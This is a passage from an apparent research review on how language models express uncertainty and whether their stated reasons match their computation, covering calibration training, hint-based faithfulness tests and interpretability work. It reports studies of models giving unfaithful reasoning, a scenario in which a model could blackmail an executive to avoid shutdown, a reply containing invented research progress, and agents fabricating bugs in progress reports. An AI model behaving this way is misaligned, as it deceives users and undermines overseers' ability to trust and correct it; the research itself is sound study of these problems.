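This is the maximum for ten samples, which becomes 1 after dividing by $\ln 10$. One answer correctly named "Flight of the Bumblebee". Another named an aria called "Kalmusinkoy" without hedging, and the researchers marked it as false. If we score that answer's verbal uncertainty as zero, the gap between internal and expressed uncertainty is 1, the largest possible. A user who received it would have no sign that the model would probably answer differently next time. When the researchers reduced the randomness of sampling, the model wrote that it could not verify the piece, so whether a user sees a warning can depend on chance.

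Across questions, the correlation between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty averaged about 0.3 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. These figures probably understate the agreement. When a model declines to answer a question every time, its semantic entropy is zero because all its refusals mean the same thing, but its verbal uncertainty is maximal. Llama-3.1-8B consistently declined 31% of PopQA questions, which helps explain why its correlation there was only 0.05, compared with 0.59 on trivia.

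The researchers then used both measures to predict which questions would get a false answer. The results below are averages over the three question sets.

| Model | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, verbal uncertainty | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Ji and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that false answers arise from a mismatch between the two kinds of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that refusals didn't count as false answers, so a measure that detects refusals would help even without such a mismatch. In every model, adding verbal uncertainty helped most on PopQA, where refusals were also most common.

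### Steering in proportion to the gap

To make models hedge when they should, the researchers steered the answers that their detector flagged as likely to be false. They set the strength of the push from the gap:

$$\alpha = \min\bigl(\max(\hat{H} - V,\; 0),\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is semantic entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, $V$ is verbal uncertainty, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is a limit chosen for each model. The method can only add doubt, since $\alpha$ is never negative. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome, averaged over the three question sets. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers were stated firmly.

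| Model | Firm and wrong, before / after | Hedged and wrong, after | Refused, before / after | Right, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 / 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 / 27.9 | 48.5 / 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 / 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 / 21.2 | 45.3 / 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 / 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 / 22.1 | 35.7 / 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 / 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 62.9 |

Firm wrong answers fell by about 30% on average. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from fewer wrong answers overall, as refusals rose, and only a third came from hedges added to wrong answers. When a model refuses, the user avoids a false claim but also loses any useful guess.

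A push in a random direction also reduced firm wrong answers. On trivia, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as low as the 19.0% reached with the hedging direction. The hedging direction worked much better on the other two sets, where the rates were 26.2% and 21.6%, compared with 35.2% and 28.8% for the random direction.

Steering turned some correct answers into refusals because semantic entropy can be high even when samples agree on the answer and differ only in detail. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in all four printed samples but varied details such as the jockey. Semantic entropy was 1.83, and the model refused to answer after steering.

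### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Steering needs access to the model's activations each time it runs. Fine-tuning can instead teach a model to hedge by itself. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built their training examples from a model's own answers, so they didn't need to know the right ones. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured what percentage of the others were consistent with each answer. They then matched that percentage to a hedge, using a table based on research into how people interpret such words, with "possible" for 40 to 55% and "very likely" for 80 to 90%. Another language model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the result.

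On PopQA, cMFG rose from 0.53 to 0.79 in OLMo2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 in OLMo2 13B. Both final scores are slightly above the 0.75 a model would get by always hedging, which suggests that the models' hedges follow their uncertainty to some extent. Tülu3 8B reached 0.71, which is below 0.75 and so isn't evidence of this. The 13B model scored almost as well on two other datasets, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three.

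The model's answers can be strange to read. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo2 13B wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. The hedge is faithful because most of the model's other samples contradict that answer, but few people would offer a name this way.

Like semantic entropy, a hedge based on agreement among a model's answers can't flag an error that the model repeats. When Ji and colleagues asked a model to divide a third by a half, it consistently treated "a third" as 3 and got 6 instead of two-thirds. A perfectly faithful model would state that wrong answer without hedging. To teach a model to doubt such answers, training has to compare its confidence with whether its answers are correct.

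### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with reinforcement learning. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

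$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when $q = p$, so the reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence is honest. The reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the added point for a right answer, this strategy still earns zero, which is never better than the expected reward of $p^2$ for stating confidence $p$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being right. The logarithmic score also rewards accurate confidence, but the added point isn't always enough to prevent this strategy. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward would be $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$, so the model would do better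 to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence and earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the amount of evidence varied. They compared this model with one rewarded only for right answers.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
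| Same kind as in training | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Average of six other datasets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average of six other datasets | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rescaling the ratings could have lowered ECE but could not have produced the gain in AUC. Part of the information behind that gain was already available in the model trained without the penalty, where the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUC of 0.72 on the first kind of question but only 0.60 on the others. On unfamiliar questions, ECE was still 0.21, which is a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

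A reward that favours honest confidence ratings doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to give them. The training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that it therefore learns only from confidence values that the model already produces. If every sampled response states 95%, right answers earn 0.9975 and wrong ones earn −0.9025, but no response shows that stating 60% would have earned more on a doubtful question. This is a serious obstacle for small models, which often give nearly the same high rating every time.

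*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, even after training with the Brier penalty, confidence ratings cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. The researchers attribute this to generating the rating as sampled text, so they replace it with a numerical readout that training can adjust directly. The number would no longer be part of the model's prose, so an interface would have to display it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written rating but also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning behind the answer.

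### Training against a reader's judgement

A Brier penalty requires a numerical probability, which ordinary prose rarely contains. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) get this probability from a reader's forecast. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. A scoring rule can grade those forecasts, and the model can be trained to write text that improves the grade.

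This approach doesn't require a fixed table of what each hedge means, because the training target is the forecast a reader makes from the whole text. But the definition applies to a particular reader, so text that leads one reader to good forecasts may mislead another who interprets "likely" differently or ignores hedges.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models against a simulated listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral-7B. A second copy of the model served as the listener, with instructions to ignore what it knew. The researchers also removed the answer itself from each response, so that the listener had to judge by the phrasing. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

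1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

About 14,000 pairs of responses to the same question, each pair with different ranks, served as training examples. A method called direct preference optimization then made the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The ranking favours caution because it treats a wrongly accepted answer as worse than a wrongly rejected one.

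Across three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the listener's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by an average of 20.7 percentage points. But the same listener had supplied the training data, so the models could have learned habits that only it responded to. The human test is better evidence. When people judged answers to 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original. They did not reject significantly more right answers, although a test of this size could miss a small increase.

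The trained models hedged more when uncertain and declined more of the questions they were likely to get wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusals, which give users no wrong answer to accept. When the models were right, they also used a more authoritative tone and added more detail. These cues help readers only as long as they correlate with correctness, and a wrong answer with the same tone and detail would presumably be harder to doubt. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the original models often added false details, including invented memories of seeing a film in the cinema.

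### A failed distillation and its rescue

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach doubt if the training examples contain too little of it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried to improve the confidence ratings that Gemma 3 4B gave its answers. The model had rated 97.7% of them at or near maximum confidence. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria before the experiment.

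He sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set each question's target rating by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right. Fine-tuning on these lowered the AUC of its ratings on new questions from 0.554 to 0.509, reduced its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and moved even more of its ratings near the maximum. Under the registered rules, this result meant he had to stop.

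The filter had removed almost all the examples of low confidence. It kept the 963 questions on which the model got all ten answers right and excluded the 729 on which it got all ten wrong. Only 308 questions had a mix of right and wrong answers, so the model could minimise its training error by always giving a high rating.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled ratings. The control makes it unlikely that the model had only learned a new format. But this result is weaker evidence than the failed registered experiment, because he chose the change after seeing what had gone wrong and tested it on only one model, in one training run.

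The ratings also became almost binary. The model gave 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% to 494, of which 22.3% were right. A user could use these ratings to decide which answers to check, but both ratings are 17 to 18 points too extreme. Accuracy on trivia remained about 7.5 points below the original model's, so training had changed the answers as well as the ratings. On a multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the answer format also changed and Cacioli had to use a different program to read it.

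The study describes the target ratings as derived from the model's own sampling and reports an AUC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. But that signal counts right answers, which requires an answer key, so it already contains the facts it is supposed to predict. The targets of Eikema and colleagues, by contrast, measure only agreement. A fairer comparison is with a linear probe that Cacioli fitted to the original model's middle-layer activations, also using labelled answers. The probe had an AUC of 0.837, so even the rescued ratings carried less information about correctness than researchers could read from the activations.

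## How the reasons a model gives relate to its computation

Readers also judge an answer by the reasons given for it. In the toy question, an explanation made a reader nearly certain of a doubtful answer. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful.

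An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia because its training text mentions Sydney more than any other Australian city. If the model gave that as its reason, the explanation would be faithful, and readers would have good grounds to doubt the answer. If its stated reason were instead that parliament moved to Sydney in 1927, some readers would find this plausible, but it would be neither true nor faithful.

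An explanation written after the answer can't influence it, although both may depend on the same earlier computation. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't always. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, studied a forecasting model that often gave the same answer with or without reasoning.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When a language model explains how it added two numbers, it can describe a correct method that it didn't use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the right answer.

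When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. This explanation doesn't match the model's computation, probably because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, but learned to add by getting better at predicting the next token.

Other researchers have found models that add in ways unlike the school method. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that finds several remainders in parallel and combines them. For 36 + 59, such a module would compute that the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 0 when divided by 5, and 5 when divided by 10.

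A reader can still use the carrying explanation to confirm that the answer is 95, but it doesn't help predict when the model will make a mistake. If the rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. A user who believed that the model carried the one would have no reason to expect an error of exactly ten.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Few computations are as easy to trace as a two-digit sum, so most tests of faithfulness change the prompt instead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then choose one of the other options at random and ask again, with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" at the start of the prompt. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and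 a faithful trace should mention it. The score is

$$F = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those traces, $F$ is 25%.

Some switches would have happened anyway, because models often change their answers when asked again. Suppose the model would have moved to the same option on 4 of the 100 questions without any hint. Then the hint caused only about 36 of the 40 switches, and a trace that didn't mention the hint could still be faithful in the other four. Researchers can estimate how many switches would have happened anyway by repeating the questions without a hint.

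In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test that used a pattern in the prompt instead of a direct suggestion. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

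Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study from Anthropic, used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the weights. The rate was 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on which classifier was used to judge whether a trace was faithful. Because the choice of classifier alone changed the rate by 13 percentage points, small differences between models are hard to interpret. The higher rates also don't show that traces became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, since the two studies used different models and methods.

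Researchers can also test a trace by changing it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, added mistakes to intermediate steps, or reworded them. If the model gives the same answer without the second half of its trace, it didn't need that half. If it ignores a mistake in a step that its argument relies on, the answer probably didn't come from that argument. These tests measure whether the model uses the trace, while the hint test measures whether the trace leaves out something the model used, so a trace could pass either kind of test and fail the other.

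### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can fail the hint test by omitting the hint and still be faithful. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option C more closely, find a good argument for it, and choose it because of that argument. The trace would then be incomplete, but the argument in it would be a cause of the answer. A trace can also mention a hint that had no influence on the reasoning.

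A model can also easily use a short hint without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that were too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. The model's written reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about long calculations than about simple influences, such as a user's stated opinion.

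A simple influence on a model's answer can be the most important one for a user to know about. Someone who writes "I think it's C, but can you check?" wants an independent opinion. If the model chooses C because the user suggested it, but gives only arguments about the subject, the user will probably count its answer as extra evidence when it isn't. The user would be too confident even if the model really used every argument in the trace.

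### The Jacobian lens

Hint tests reveal only influences that researchers have added. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for other influences by searching a model's activations for concepts it could put into words, whether or not it did. The researchers work at Anthropic, and most of their experiments used the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

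Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model writes, both immediately and later on. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. The researchers computed it from each layer to the final layer, then averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

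Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. The average removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps an activation's general tendency to produce a word.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final step, which produces a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words. For example, when the model is partway through processing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

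The method also gives each token its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be built by adding together a small number of these directions:

$$h_J = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $v_i$ are the token directions, $a_i$ is the amount of each, and $k$ is usually at most 25. Any activation is the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

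### Swapping concepts

The researchers tested whether the J-space affects the output by swapping one concept for another. If an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction, the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. After this swap, the model said the animal had 6 legs instead of 8.

In one series of tests, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. In another, it had to answer questions like the one about the spider, which require an unstated intermediate step. The researchers also represented each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it. They then split this average into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each separately.

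| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five words | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the average | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part influenced the output much more than the remainder did, even though it accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second. When the remainder did have an effect, it was mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

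The result for naming items is partly expected, because the researchers selected the J-space directions for their effect on words. A direction that makes "rugby" more likely should make the model name rugby. The two-step questions are a better test, because the model never writes "spider" and has to use the concept to work out the answer.

A further test was whether the same swap worked for several different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of replacing France with China, which changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But across all the countries, months, animals and numbers tested, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The France example is therefore evidence that several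 computations can share one representation, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

### Processing outside the J-space

Much of a model's behavior seems not to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

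A second example is closer to explaining how an answer came about. To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, the lens found no numbers in its J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". The swap then changed the answer to "65". The model could therefore use the line length to place breaks without the J-space, but it used the J-space to report that length.

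Next, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the experiment, but the model still did well on multiple-choice exams and at finding answers in a text. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written steps can replace some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise hold in its activations, and that they therefore contribute to the answer on such problems.

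If the model can report only what reaches the J-space, it would have to make up an explanation for any other processing from what it has learned about such tasks. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic published with the study, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache connect this idea to the addition example. They compare it with people inventing explanations for their own choices, but say there isn't yet enough evidence for a similar split in language models.

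Arithmetic takes place at least partly in the J-space. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared there in that order. These are the results of each step, and they don't show how the model added 4 and 17. A model might be able to report accurately that it got 21 as an intermediate result, but not how it calculated it.

### Reasons that don't appear in the answer

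The lens also revealed concepts that seemed relevant to a reply but were missing from it. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Its reply left them out and described invented research progress. While the model processed the search results, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that it had classified them as an attempt to manipulate it. A user couldn't have learned from the reply why the results were omitted or that the progress was invented. These words can't establish why the model ignored the results, but they give researchers an explanation to test.

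In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, choosing an option the model would normally reject. The model then argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they instead started the reply with a factual error, or with a choice that didn't fit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. The model can therefore defend a preference it didn't choose, and a reader couldn't tell this from the text. The word "BUT" was prominent in the J-space just after the unwanted choice. The researchers describe this as an unvoiced objection, though "but" might only have been a likely next word.

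The researchers also tested a reason that the model often did state. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model's internal representations, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The stated reason seems to have influenced its behaviour, but it can't be the only cause, since the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of runs after the removal.

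Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a problem with this experiment in his part of the commentary. Removing those directions might only stop the model from writing that the scenario was a test, and leaving that out could change the rest of its reasoning. In that case, the written reasoning would still have influenced the decision, but the experiment would provide less evidence about the model's internal assessment.

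Training may make such omissions less common. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers when interrupted mid-task and asked to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The model had to write a short progress report, which was scored from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real). Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing J-space directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. At least in these tests, training a model on what it would say when questioned changed what it disclosed without being questioned.

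### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can test whether a model's report about itself depends on its internal state by changing that state and asking the model about it. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) did this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations. Lindsey told the model that he might have inserted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when he added the pattern at the most effective layer and strength. It almost never reported a thought when he had inserted nothing.

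The low rate of false reports matters as much as the 20% detection rate, because a model that often claimed to notice something would sometimes name the right concept only because steering had made the word more likely. In this experiment, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before it had written the concept's name. Its report therefore depended on its activations in some trials, but it missed most of the inserted concepts.

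Gurnee and colleagues later made the test easier by starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the thought. When they inserted the concept "lightning" while the model processed the user's message, it named lightning in its reply. Across many concepts, it named the right one in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention components best at copying J-space content from one token to another. Disabling the same number of random components didn't reduce the rate, so the answer seems to depend on information carried over from the earlier message.

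The prompt required the model to name a thought, so it named one even when the researchers had inserted nothing. Its most likely answer was "elephant", which may still have come from its activations, because "elephant" was already near the top of the J-space while the model processed the prompt. A user who asks "what made you choose that?" also assumes the model can name a reason. The model may then give a reason that reflects activations that had no part in producing the answer.

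### Doubts about a single workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate systems at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The part of the comparison that matters for judging a model's explanations is whether the model has one shared store of information that it can both reason with and report.

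Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept in the commentary that some representations are more accessible than others, but they are less sure that the accessible ones form a unified system. Different kinds of information might become reportable through separate mechanisms, and the lens would still find them all because it detects anything that affects future words. If so, a model's ability to report a country or an animal would be weak evidence that it could report what made it choose an answer.

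Dehaene and Naccache point out several differences from the human workspace. A model processes each token in a single pass through its layers, without the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at a time, far more than the three or four usually estimated for human working memory. Later experiments found that many of the 25 were related words for one idea, which makes this difference smaller. In experiments with mixed inputs, the model settled on one of two concepts fairly abruptly, as the theory predicts, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider this only partly established.

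They also suggest testing whether the J-space contains the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. This would connect their work to the confidence state that Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline after an answer. A model might be able to describe that state in ordinary prose if it lies in the J-space, but training might have to make it available first if it lies outside.

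Nanda and his students repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results for translation and spelling mistakes, and found that swaps weakly affected what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the model was smaller or their set-up had errors. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The representations of France and Paris, for example, may be so similar that changing one partly changes the other, in which case a successful swap wouldn't prove that the model reasoned in two steps. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for Claude.

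Nanda accepts the main finding that models store intermediate concepts in a form the lens can partly read. He expects the lens to miss some important concepts and to flag others that play no role, so he recommends using it to suggest explanations rather than confirm them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that some of its lists make no sense to a human reader.

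### Traces and summaries in products

Users of commercial reasoning models often don't see the text that researchers test for faithfulness. In 2025, OpenAI told developers in its documentation that it did not reveal its models' raw reasoning but could provide a summary. Anthropic stated in its documentation that its Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a different model, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had returned the full text. Google offered "thought summaries" of Gemini's reasoning. People who run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 themselves can read the full reasoning text.

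A model's final answer can omit information from its reasoning trace, even when the trace isn't summarized. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints more often in their traces than in their answers, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight models. A user who reads only the answer may therefore not learn that a hint influenced it, even when the model acknowledged this in its trace.

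A summary can lose the same information because it leaves out most of the text. One sentence about the user's suggestion may look minor in a trace of several thousand words, even if the suggestion determined the answer. At the rates from *Lie to Me*, traces would mention the hint in 70 to 83% of cases. If summaries kept half of those mentions, users would see the hint mentioned in only 35 to 41% of cases.

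A summary can also easily lose signs of doubt. A model might try two methods, get different results, and choose one without a good reason. A summary that described only the chosen method would be accurate about that method, but it would make the answer look more certain than the trace did. If another model writes the summary, words such as "clearly" or "probably" may reflect that model's style rather than the original reasoning. Developers could test for these problems by running the hint test on summaries as well as traces, and by checking whether a summary mentions the alternatives the model considered.

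## How readers turn wording and length into belief

A reader who sees "probably" in an answer has to decide how much doubt the word signals. Psychologists such as David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten have studied such phrases since the 1980s. They found that people disagree about how probable "likely" is, and that even one person uses it for a wide range of probabilities. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that people still tend to find words more intuitive than numbers.

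Disagreement about what words mean harms calibration more than it harms discrimination. Suppose a model writes "likely" on answers with a 75% chance of being right and "possibly" on answers with a 40% chance. One reader takes these words to mean 60% and 30%, and another takes them to mean 90% and 50%. Both are off by 10 to 15 points, but both can tell which answers are more likely to be right. They would lose that ability only if they ranked the words differently from the model or saw no difference between them. This is most likely to happen with phrases that mix certainty with doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that some people relied on answers with such phrases and others did not.

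Researchers often use a language model to score hedges in place of human readers, as Yona and colleagues did. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines how models interpret hedges differently from people, so a model's score may not match what a person would believe. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead uses human ratings of 50 model-written versions of the same answer, ranging from highly confident to a refusal.

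### The calibration and discrimination gaps

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge real model output. Across their two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o-mini (mostly called GPT-4o in the study) answered trivia questions in a few words, and the researchers used P(True) as the measure of its confidence.

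In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. None of them saw the model's confidence.

| Model and questions | AUC, model / readers | ECE, model / readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 / 0.589 | 0.104 / 0.264 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 / 0.602 | 0.154 / 0.291 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.781 / 0.593 | 0.141 / 0.165 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and some of that advantage may come from what they already knew. People often give round numbers, which produces ties, and the way the study handles ties could exaggerate the gap a little.

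The calibration gap is less consistent. It is large for the multiple-choice questions but almost disappears for the trivia. On the trivia, the model was somewhat underconfident and readers were still too confident, but ECE doesn't distinguish between these errors. GPT-4o-mini's readers were therefore not much worse calibrated than the model, but they were far worse at telling which answers were wrong.

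The choice of questions also affects the calibration results. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so they included many more doubtful ones than usual. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who correctly believed that it usually gets 85% right would have overestimated its accuracy here by 22 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that default explanations hide differences between answers, but weaker evidence about how much people overestimate a model in everyday use.

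Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic, meaning they expected to get more than half of its questions right, did no better than other readers. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the other, with no clear evidence of a real difference, and the two groups' calibration was nearly identical.

### The effects of hedges and length

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in stated confidence and length. The researchers prompted each model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long or short explanation. In a third version, they removed the explanation and left only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones.

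Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones and over 100 for short ones compared with none.

Longer text didn't help readers recognise errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did. Both AUCs are slightly lower than in the first experiment. This makes sense because the researchers varied the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so readers who relied on them were using an uninformative cue.

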